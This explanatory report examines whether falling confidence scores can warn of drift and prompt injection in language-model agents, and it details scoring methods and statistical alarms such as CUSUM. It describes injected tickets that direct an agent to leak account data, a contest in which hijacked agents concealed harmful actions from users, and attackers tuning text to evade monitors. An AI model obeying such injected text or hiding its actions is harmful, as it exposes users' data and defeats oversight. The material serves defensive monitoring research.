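# Falling confidence scores as an early warning of distribution drift and prompt injection in language-model agents

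## The proposal and the two failures it is meant to catch

A language-model agent is a language model that reads a task, calls a software tool, reads the result, and continues in a loop until it has finished. A common example is an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It reads each ticket, assigns it one of four priorities, looks up the customer's account, passes the ticket to a team and e-mails the customer a reply. Its work on one ticket is a run, and each decision or tool call in that run is a step. The operator (the company that deploys the agent) can record a confidence score, a number representing how sure the model is of its output, for each run or step.

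A language-model agent can fail without crashing. It keeps sorting tickets and sending mail, and the servers report no errors, but its answers are wrong. Staff could catch this by checking every ticket, but then the agent would save them no work. One proposal is to monitor the agent's confidence scores and treat a decline as an early warning that its inputs have changed or that someone is attacking it.

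### Drift, injection and jailbreaks

Asya Melnik, who designs AI agents, presented a drift scenario in *The Day the Agent Started Lying (Politely)*, a 2026 talk at the Python conference PyCon DE. A ticket-sorting agent goes into service in January. In June the company launches a new way for customers to log in, and tickets start to include terms that the agent's instructions do not cover. This is input drift, in which the kinds of input change but the right answer to each stays the same.

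The launch also changes some of the right answers. Before June, a ticket about logging in usually came from a customer who could not reach the product, and it deserved a high priority. Afterwards, many such tickets concern a setting that takes fifteen minutes to correct, so "medium" is right. A change in the right answer is called concept drift, and it can happen even when the inputs stay the same. If the company redefines "urgent" one Monday, the agent gives Tuesday's tickets the same priorities as before, with the same confidence, and some of those priorities are now wrong. In Melnik's scenario, the dashboards stay green for five months, until support engineers complain about 113 tickets that the agent had wrongly sent them as urgent.

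Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. For example, an outsider might file a ticket whose last paragraph tells the agent to e-mail another customer's account details to an outside address. Injection is indirect when the text reaches the model inside material it is processing, such as a web page, an e-mail or the result of a tool call. Microsoft (2026) describes a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions, which Google's Gemini assistant took in as context while answering a harmless question. A hijacked run is one in which the agent carries out the injected instruction.

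A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer jailbreaks the support agent by talking it into writing malware. That customer knows what is happening and wants the result, whereas the victim of an indirect injection usually doesn't know that anything has happened.

Drift and injection affect a confidence score differently. Drift builds up over days or months and shows in averages over many runs. An injection can do its damage in one step of one run, and a single bad run among thousands barely moves an average. Injected text, unlike drift, also comes from an attacker, who can rewrite it until the agent obeys and, if he has access to a copy of the monitor, until the monitor raises no alarm either. Evidence that confidence falls under drift is therefore only weak evidence that it falls under attack.

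### How often injection works

Prompt injection still works on some models trained to resist it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

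In each of the contest's 41 scenarios, the attacker received an unfinished exchange between a user and an agent and filled in one gap in a piece of outside material. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to look for urgent e-mails. The attacker controls a marketing e-mail in the inbox and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an automatic check tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored whether the final reply concealed it from the user.

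Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to bring about, which real attackers seldom do. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model successes kept rising roughly in step with attempts. The 13 models belong to the 2025 generation, so the exact percentages do not apply to models released since.

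The contest also shows why an operator might want a signal from inside the model. The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, and the successful attacks mostly left a reply that looked normal. The tool log would contain the bad action, but such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. They leave open whether monitoring a model's written reasoning or its internal activations would expose these attacks. Confidence is another candidate, and it would take less extra work to monitor if the operator already records it.

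### Who recommends watching confidence

The advice comes from people who build and host agents, and it is stronger on drift than on prompt injection. In a PyCon DE talk, Melnik proposes tracking the entropy of the agent's class probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the four priorities. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one priority and reaches its maximum, 2 bits, when it assigns a quarter to each. High entropy means low confidence. Melnik computes it over a moving window of recent tickets, alongside five other signals, including the rate at which the agent falls back on "unknown", the shift in the tickets' vocabulary and the share of decisions that staff override. She treats one alarm as a reason to keep watching and two as a reason to investigate. If several different kinds of signal raise alarms together, she would change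 the agent's prompt or model.

In Melnik's demonstration, the fallback rate rose first. That is mildly encouraging for the proposal, since a fallback also indicates low confidence, but the demonstration is not a test. Melnik generated the tickets herself to imitate failures she had seen in real work that she could not show in public. When an audience member asked how to get a good confidence value out of a language model, she agreed that it was difficult and offered no method. Her proposal for the talk also promises to detect "quiet, confident failure modes", which a falling confidence score would miss. She relies on the other signals to catch those.

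Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly tells operators in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of its guidance for agent builders, to collect two to four weeks of data on normal behaviour, including the distribution of confidence scores, and to look for departures from it. AWS says this is meant to warn teams of emerging problems before they affect users. It also asks operators to distinguish between input drift (which it calls data drift), concept drift and a plain decline in output quality, because a team that confuses them will fix the wrong problem.

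A companion page on security, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, comes closer to the proposal. It recommends storing past decisions with their confidence scores and flagging a new decision for human review if its score "deviates significantly from the historical average for that operation type". This rule would flag rises as well as falls. The scores also come from outside the agent, mainly from a check on whether the source material supports its response, so they do not directly measure the model's uncertainty.

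AWS is sceptical of the agent's confidence on the decisions where an attack would do most harm. A low score helps a reviewer judge whether a recommendation is correct. But when a reviewer is deciding whether to allow a risky action, AWS considers the agent's own confidence "less useful because the agent would not have proposed the action" had it judged the action wrong. That reviewer should rely on independent checks: anomaly detection, policy rules, and warnings from the software that screens incoming text for manipulation. Our ticket agent would be taking such an action if it e-mailed account details to a stranger.

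Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among them, announced on 1 May. The agencies tell operators to monitor agents for "emerging data drift and other anomalous patterns", to compare behaviour with a baseline, and to have agents stop and call a human in uncertain situations. They add that degraded or unusual performance could indicate that someone has compromised the agent, but they do not mention confidence scores as a way to detect any of this.

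Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give some idea of why official advice is thin. They are current or former staff of the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Practitioners told them that monitoring lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure. The unsolved problems they list include detecting drift and the shortage of correct answers to compare with a live system's output. One participant complained that people ignore measuring uncertainty altogether, but Rao and colleagues do not endorse a confidence score as the answer.

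Neither government document says that falling confidence is a sign of drift or of injection, though guidance from the international standards body ISO, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the security foundation OWASP may differ. Nor does Melnik or AWS say that a fall in confidence reveals an injection. Combining their advice produces the idea. The agencies hold that compromise may show up as degraded performance, and the practitioners hold that degraded performance may show up as lower confidence. Together, these suggest that compromise lowers confidence, but that conclusion fails if the agent performs the attacker's task smoothly.

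### Four claims and how to test them

The proposal bundles together four claims, and an experiment that supports one of them may leave the others untouched:

1. The score reflects the chance of error, so that runs with low scores go wrong more often than runs with high scores.
2. The score falls when the failure occurs, whether the failure is drift or a hijacked run.
3. The score falls before the harm is done, for example before the agent sends the e-mail.
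4. The operator can tell this fall from harmless changes, such as a week of unusually long tickets that the agent nevertheless handles correctly.

A confidence score might predict errors well on ordinary tickets but stay high throughout a hijacked run, because the injected instruction is clear and leaves little uncertainty about what to do. Or it might fall only in the closing message to the customer, after the agent has sent out the account details. Even a score that falls promptly in every failure is a poor alarm if it falls just as far whenever the company changes its ticket form.

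Researchers use three measures to test these claims. The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If the agent gives 200 tickets a confidence of 80% and gets 160 of them right, it is calibrated at that level. If it still reports 80% on such tickets after a product launch but gets only 120 of 200 right, its accuracy has dropped to 60% and it is no longer calibrated. An agent that is well calibrated before a change may therefore be poorly calibrated afterward, when the operator needs the score.

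A calibrated score can still be useless for picking out bad cases. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every ticket and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to tell which tickets are wrong. Researchers measure how well a score separates bad cases from good ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Here, lower confidence means a higher alarm score. Suppose three hijacked runs have confidences of 40%, 60% and 80%, and four normal runs have 50%, 70%, 90% and 90%. The hijacked run has the lower confidence in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, hijacked runs tend to have higher confidence than normal ones, so an operator who investigates low-confidence runs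 is mostly looking at healthy ones.

The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that set off the alarm. It depends on where the operator sets the threshold, and when attacks are rare, even a low rate can give staff far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the ticket agent completes 10,000 runs in a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. An alarm that catches 8 of the 10 and has a false-alarm rate of 2% also goes off for about 200 of the 9,990 normal runs. Staff then have about 208 alarms to investigate, and only one in 26 is real. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it is based on comparing one bad case with one good case, regardless of how rare bad cases are.

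## Where an agent's confidence score comes from

Operators have to build an agent's confidence score themselves, because a language model doesn't have one built in. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Operators can calculate a score from these probabilities, or get one by asking the model or a second model further questions. These methods need different amounts of computation and can give very different numbers for the same decision.

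Suppose the ticket agent is assigning a priority, and its model gives "medium" a probability of 0.5, "high" 0.25, and "urgent" and "low" 0.125 each. The model writes "medium" and then nine tokens of fixed formatting, each with a probability of 0.99.

### Scores computed from token probabilities

The simplest score is the mean token log-probability:

mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

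Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token it wrote, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. A value near 0 means high confidence. For the ticket agent, ln 0.5 is −0.693 and ln 0.99 is −0.010, so the mean is (−0.693 − 9 × 0.010) / 10, or about −0.078. The exponential of that is a probability of 0.92. The dashboard shows 92% for a decision the model gave 50%, because the average includes nine near-certain formatting tokens and only one token for the decision.

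*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) converts the mean m to a 0-to-1 scale with the curve 1 / (1 + e^−(2m + 3)), which gives 94% here. The choice of curve doesn't change how runs rank, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. But an operator who sets an alarm at "below 80%" is picking a point on an arbitrary scale. The score needs no extra call to the model, but it can only be computed once the output is finished, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds with the small models Nguyen tested.

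Next-token entropy uses all the probabilities at a position, whichever token the model goes on to write:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), summed over the possible next tokens

For the priority, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, close to the 2-bit maximum for four options. If the random draw had produced "low", the log-probability of that token would have been −2.08 instead of −0.69, but the entropy would still be 1.75 bits.

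The full entropy sum runs over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but commercial services return only the few most likely ones. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) tests whether those few are enough. Its score, the entropy production rate, is the entropy of the top K tokens at each position, averaged over the whole output. On 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.01%. Computing the score takes about 80 microseconds. A low temperature, which makes a model's choices less random, doesn't distort the score, because services such as OpenAI's typically report probabilities from before the temperature is applied.

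When the answer is one of a few labels, the operator can take the probability of the chosen label's first token and divide it by the total of the first-token probabilities for all the labels. For the ticket agent this gives 50%, which is the number the operator wanted. This method fails if the model opens with "This ticket concerns" instead of a label, or if two labels start with the same token. It also leaves out the agent's later decisions, such as which address it e-mails.

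The same calculation turns the answer to a yes/no question into a score. Nguyen asks the model, before it answers, whether it is confident that it can answer correctly, and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). This took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and an operator could run it before the agent acts. In a variant called P(True), the model judges afterwards whether the answer is true. Responses to such questions are sensitive to the rest of the prompt. When Nguyen's prompt mentioned that a search of reference material had found nothing relevant, the model leaned towards "no" even on questions it could answer.

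### Scores from further questions

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked, for instance, how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 1. It requires only one short extra call, or a few extra tokens in the original one, and works with any model that can follow the request. But the model generates the number like any other text, so it need not match the model's token probabilities or its actual accuracy.

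Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree:

agreement = samples that give the most common answer / all samples

With the probabilities above, about five in ten samples would say "medium", for an agreement of 50%. Counting works for labels but not for sentences, since a model can give the same answer in ten different wordings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The operator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups:

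semantic entropy = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …), where q₁ is the share of samples in the first group

Suppose the agent drafts five replies to a locked-out customer. In four of them it promises access today, each time in different words, and in the fifth it promises access tomorrow. The entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if each reply counts as a different string. Grouping the replies by meaning splits them 80 to 20, which gives a semantic entropy of only 0.72 bits.

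Grouping the answers is the hard part. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that the original method uses a classifier to test whether each answer implies the other. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a version that clusters embeddings of the answers (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Embeddings can place "refund the customer" close to "do not refund the customer", even though the difference between them is what matters for an agent. Pesaranghader and Li also warn that the temperature needs tuning, because too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little hides real disagreement.

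Sampling is slow and expensive. In tests by Moslonka and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers with one another, took at least 10 seconds per answer with ten samples. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so nine extra samples of 500 tokens for each of 10,000 runs a day would cost $450 a day, excluding input. The operator must also sample the agent's decisions without carrying them out, because otherwise a customer could receive ten e-mails instead of one.

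No number of samples will reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model answers "urgent" in all ten samples and the right answer is "medium", agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero. Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that token entropy has the same weakness.

A judge is a second model that reads the task and the agent's output and grades the result. It can catch mistakes that the agent made with high confidence. It requires another model call, often to a larger model. The grade also depends on the judge, so it may drop because the agent got worse or merely because the judge's developer updated the judge. Published figures tend to overstate how well judges perform. In the study by Moslonka and colleagues, the judge Gemma 3 12B agreed with human graders on 95.7% of 1,333 answers, but it was given the correct answer, which an operator's judge won't have. Nguyen had two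 Claude models grade the same 100 answers, and they disagreed on 13%. A judge that reads the ticket is also exposed to any instruction an attacker has hidden in it.

### Surprise, wording and action

A dashboard labelled "uncertainty" may show any of three quantities: how improbable the input text is under the model, uncertainty about the next word, or uncertainty about whether the action is right.

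Surprise at the input is usually given as perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−mean log-probability)

Here the mean covers the ticket's tokens, using the probabilities the model would have given them if it had been writing the ticket. Misspellings, unusual product names and pasted error codes all raise the perplexity, so a ticket full of codes can score very high even when its priority is obvious. The formula also works on the agent's own output, where perplexity is the mean log-probability in another form (1.08 in the example above). An operator who finds a chart of "perplexity" therefore has to check whether it measures the ticket or the agent's output.

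Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and much of that uncertainty has nothing to do with the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is certain that it should restore a customer's access, and starts its e-mail with "Hi", "Hello" or "Dear" with equal probability. The entropy of that first word is 1.58 bits, about as high as for real uncertainty between three priorities. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms caused by this kind of uncertainty over style or phrasing, and found them more pronounced at the start of an output. Measuring only the first token is therefore a bad idea for an e-mail, though it is sensible for a label.

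The reverse happens in the priority example, where the average was high because nine of the ten tokens were almost certain, even though the model was close to evenly split on the priority itself. A longer explanation after the label hides this uncertainty further, because the sentences justifying "medium" are fairly predictable once the model has written it.

Scores taken from the agent don't measure whether its action is right. When the company redefines "urgent", nothing causes those scores, including agreement among samples, to change. A judge could catch the resulting errors, but only if someone had given it the new rule.

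### Which scores track correctness

Nguyen compared several scores on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main test used between 931 and 999 exam questions per model, each with ten options, from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. The comparison included a trained estimator, a simplified version of a system called RouteLLM. It is a small classifier that learns from 1,000 labelled examples to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

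| Score | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| Classifier trained on questions | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 |
| Yes/no self-assessment | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Agreement between two samples | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.604 |

The untrained log-probability clearly beat the classifier on Qwen and tied with it on the other two models. Nguyen writes in the abstract that the trained baseline "never exceeds" the untrained score, which is a little too strong, since the classifier was slightly ahead on Llama. The classifier was trained only on the exam questions, and on short trivia questions it fell to 0.546, while the log-probability averaged 0.782. Averaging all the scores gave worse results on every model, most of all on Qwen, where the result dropped to 0.523. Agreement probably did poorly because Nguyen used a crude version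 of it, which measured word overlap between just two answers.

An AUROC near 0.68 is less useful than it may sound. Nguyen simulated sending the least confident questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. The small models averaged 35.8% accuracy on their own, and Claude 78.7%. Passing on the 20% of questions with the lowest log-probabilities raised accuracy to 45.3%. But passing on a random 20% would be expected to give about 44.4%, so at that setting the score contributed less than one percentage point. At 60% the gap was wider, 65.1% against an expected 61.5%. (Questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for Claude too, which holds the gain down.)

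Moslonka and colleagues had better results, partly with a different kind of training. On trivia questions and four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, their plain entropy production rate had AUROCs of 0.746 to 0.814. SelfCheckGPT, with its ten samples, ranged from 0.701 to 0.811 and won on only one of the four models. They then trained a weighted version:

score = average over positions of (b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b_K s_K) + (g₁ max s₁ + … + g_K max s_K)

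In this formula, s₁ is the most likely token's contribution to the entropy at a position, −p log₂ p, and s₂ is the second most likely token's. The formula takes the maximum of each over the whole output, so one uncertain position counts even in a long, otherwise confident answer. The weights b and g come from a logistic regression on answers labelled right or wrong. This raised the AUROC to between 0.820 and 0.858, and most of the improvement came from the top eight to ten tokens.

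The two studies trained on different inputs, which is why they seem to disagree on whether training is worthwhile. Nguyen's classifier received only the question. The weighted entropy score starts from the probabilities the model produced while answering, so it can separate a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Its accuracy fell to between 0.648 and 0.732 on a second set of questions not used in training, but it still outperformed the untrained version there.

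Moslonka and colleagues also ran a test closer to an agent's work. They wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. Answering without the pages is much like answering after a failed document search. The untrained score detected the missing pages with AUROCs of 0.731 to 0.910, and the trained one with 0.818 to 0.936. The sample was small, though, and covered only one report.

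Xia and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence score stays stable when only the wording of a prompt changes, and whether it changes when the answer does. They tested ten scores on four sets of factual questions, using eleven models, including GPT-4o and models with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. To test rewording, they gave each model ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence in answers that meant the same. The scores hardly changed, with an average standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for two of the question sets, SciQ and PopQA.

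That is somewhat reassuring for an operator who tidies up the agent's instructions. It is weaker evidence about customers who phrase the same problem in different ways, because Xia and colleagues changed only the instruction and kept the question fixed.

Most scores did badly on the other half of the test. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured the difference between the confidence in the most common answer and in the rarest one. They then subtracted the variation among different wordings of the common answer. The result was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA for stated confidence, 0.17 and 0.20 for a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). This suggests that a model that gives "medium" 90% confidence would often give "urgent" nearly the same. The measure counts change in either direction, so even a high value doesn't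 prove that the worse answer gets the lower score. They left out scores based on repeated samples, which don't fit their method.

They also showed in a simulation that a score can look good without using the answer at all. They gave each imaginary question a difficulty and made the confidence score depend only on that. The score was almost perfectly calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard tickets may therefore mean only that the score is lower on hard tickets.

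Stated confidence was again among the weaker ways to pick out right answers, with AUROCs of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA. Token probabilities scored 0.68 and 0.84. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did best on both sets, with 0.75 and 0.88, but it requires access to the model's weights. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of answers. For token probabilities, the average gap was 8 percentage points on SciQ and 39 on PopQA, even though they ranked answers better on PopQA than on SciQ. For stated confidence, it was 15 and 61.

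If an operator can access token probabilities, these results favour using them over asking the model how sure it is. But all three studies used questions with short, checkable answers, and mostly models now considered small or old by the standards of late 2026. None of the studies scored tool calls.

### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

In late 2026, the scores with the best evidence behind them are hard to get from the newest commercial models. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. The option covers the message text, but tool calls come back in a separate field, and OpenAI doesn't promise probabilities for those. An operator might therefore get a score for the agent's closing reply but none for the call that sent the account details.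 The option also doesn't cover input tokens, so an operator can't use it to measure the perplexity of a ticket.

OpenAI also cautions that newer reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, may not support every option. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, and developers can't turn its reasoning off. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log-probabilities.

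Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report getting log-probabilities from three slightly older models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although requests for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The tests that specify a reasoning setting used "none". According to an error message that one user quotes for the original GPT-5 models, reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. OpenAI lists "none" as a setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Terra is worth a test request.

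In another forum report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels found that both models returned an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed JSON format, which many agents use to record decisions. A user in a second forum thread, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, claims that OpenAI filters out special tokens, such as those that signal a function call, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. If so, the reported probabilities wouldn't show how close the model came to calling a tool. OpenAI's documentation doesn't confirm either report.

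Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models and withdrew them from its newest ones within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers report that requests for log-probabilities from the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews worked until one day they failed. A developer called J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply is a forum post, not formal documentation, but it matches what developers saw. At least one reseller's gateway to Anthropic's Claude models also rejects requests for log-probabilities with an error.

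An operator whose model returns none has several ways out, each with a drawback:

- Run an open-weight model, which gives access to every probability, including those for tool calls and for the input. The operator then has to accept that model's abilities and pay for the hardware.
- Choose a commercial model that returns log-probabilities when its reasoning is off. The score then describes an agent that doesn't reason, and possibly a less capable one.
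- Have a separate open-weight model compute the probabilities of the agent's output. Pesaranghader and Li point out that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can differ from the agent's because of its knowledge or style.
- Sample the decision several times, ask for a stated confidence, or use a judge. These work through any interface, at the costs described above. With GPT-6 Astra, the operator can't adjust the temperature to get a useful spread of samples.

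Even if providers restored log-probabilities for the final answer, they could miss uncertainty in the model's hidden reasoning. A model may switch between "medium" and "high" for several paragraphs, settle on "medium", and then write that answer with a probability close to 1 because the reasoning already contains the decision. Repeated sampling avoids this problem if each sample includes new reasoning, but the operator pays for the reasoning in every sample.

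## From a series of scores to an alarm and its cause

The operator can learn very little from a single low score. Suppose the ticket agent handles 400 tickets a day with an average confidence of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.16, meaning that scores typically lie about 0.16 from the average. Many ordinary tickets will then score below 0.7. To turn the scores into a warning, the operator needs a baseline, a rule for deciding when a departure from it is too large to be chance, and a way to find the cause.

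### Baseline and window

Averages vary less than single scores. The mean of n independent runs has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

standard error = standard deviation / √n

For one day of the ticket agent's work, the standard error is 0.16 / √400, or 0.008. If average confidence falls permanently to 0.81, nobody could see the change in single runs, but it is 1.25 standard errors of the daily mean. Over a week of 2,800 runs, the standard error shrinks to 0.003, and the same fall is 3.3 standard errors. But the operator then gets only one number a week, and if the fall begins on a Thursday, that week's mean still includes three days from before it. Short windows are therefore better for detecting large, sudden drops, and long windows for small, lasting ones.

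The baseline can stay fixed or move along with the data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two in a simulation of five agents, built on GPT-4o mini, that questioned one another and updated their memories as facts changed. They tracked a summary of how the agents' answers shifted over time, not confidence, and raised an alarm whenever it left this band:

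baseline mean ± c × baseline standard deviation

With a fixed baseline, the alarm went off repeatedly because the agents were learning new facts, as they should. A moving baseline covering the last 200 steps removed most of those false alarms. Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a planted answer. The alarm caught the change when the agent switched over within 10 steps. But when the switch took 800 steps, the moving baseline shifted along with it, and the summary stayed mostly inside the band while the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching gradual changes.

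The ticket agent could drift in the same way. Suppose its average confidence slips by 0.0001 a day. If the baseline covers the previous 14 days, each day's mean is only about 0.00075 below it, less than a tenth of a standard error. After 100 days confidence has fallen from 0.82 to 0.81, and the operator has had almost no chance of noticing. A fixed baseline would show the whole fall, so it's safer to keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after staff have checked a sample of recent tickets and found that the agent still gets them right.

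### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small shortfalls that would mean nothing on their own. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The operator first expresses each day's shortfall in standard errors:

z = (0.82 − the day's mean) / 0.008

The operator then updates a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the slack, a constant k, every day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Because S can't go below zero, a run of good days doesn't hide a later fall. This one-sided version reacts only to declines.

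A textbook chapter on such charts, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, sets the slack at half the shift that the user wants to catch quickly, measured in standard errors. A slack of 0.5 is therefore tuned to a fall of one standard error. The chapter pairs it with a threshold of 5. Here is an invented week for the ticket agent, beginning on the day its true average drops to 0.81:

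| Day | Mean confidence | Shortfall z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.812 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.806 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.810 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.814 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.806 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The total, S, passes 5 on day 7. This is typical, since the average shortfall is 1.25 and the slack removes 0.5, so S grows by about 0.75 a day and reaches 5 in about 5 / 0.75 = 6.7 days. No single day in the table is more than two standard errors below the baseline. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single day falls three standard errors below the baseline would take 25 days on average to detect this decline.

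The simpler rule detects big drops faster. According to the textbook chapter, a shift of three standard errors takes an average of 2.0 periods to detect with three-standard-error limits and 2.6 with CUSUM, which is why many users run both.

The total also helps after the alarm. S was last at zero just before day 1, which dates the start of the fall, and the chapter gives a formula for the new mean:

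new mean ≈ baseline − standard error × (k + S / days since S was last zero)

This gives 0.82 − 0.008 × (0.5 + 5.25 / 7), or 0.81. After a repair, the operator can restart S at half the threshold instead of zero, so that the alarm sounds sooner if the repair failed. According to the chapter, this cuts the average time to catch a shift of one standard error from 10.4 periods to 6.35, with only slightly more false alarms.

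The same arithmetic works on any ordered series of scores. For example, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the entropies of successive tokens within one prompt.

### Comparing two windows

CUSUM on the mean misses changes in the scores that don't shift their mean. For example, the agent might become more confident on easy tickets and less confident on hard ones while the average stays at 0.82. To detect this, the operator can compare the full distribution of scores in a recent window with that in a reference window.

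The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does so by comparing, for every possible score, the share of runs in each window that scored at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If it exceeds a limit that depends on the number of runs, the operator concludes that the windows differ. With 400 runs in each window, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.096 only 5% of the time. So if 20% of the reference runs score 0.70 or less and 32% of today's do, the gap at that score is 0.12 and the alarm goes off.

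This breadth makes the test less sensitive to a plain fall in the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall in the mean from 0.82 to 0.81 produces a true gap of 0.025. A gap that small reaches the 5% limit only if each window has about 6,000 runs, or 15 days of tickets.

A permutation test lets the operator choose what to compare, such as the mean or the share of very low scores. The operator calculates the difference between the two windows, then pools the scores, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the difference again. After several thousand random splits, the p-value is the share that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, which measures how easily chance could produce the result. If the mean is 0.82 on one day and 0.81 on another, about 38% of splits would give a difference that large, so the test provides almost no evidence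 of a change. The figure drops to about 2% if the same means come from two full weeks.

### The mix of labels

An operator whose model returns no probabilities can still count its decisions. The chi-squared test compares how often the agent chose each label in two windows:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are those the operator would see if both windows had the same mix of labels. Suppose the agent marked 40 tickets urgent, 80 high, 200 medium and 80 low on a reference day, and today's counts are 60, 100, 170 and 70. Averaging the two days gives expected counts of 50, 90, 185 and 75. Summing over both days gives χ² = 9.3. This is a modest warning, because it exceeds the 5% limit for four labels (7.8) but not the 1% limit (11.3).

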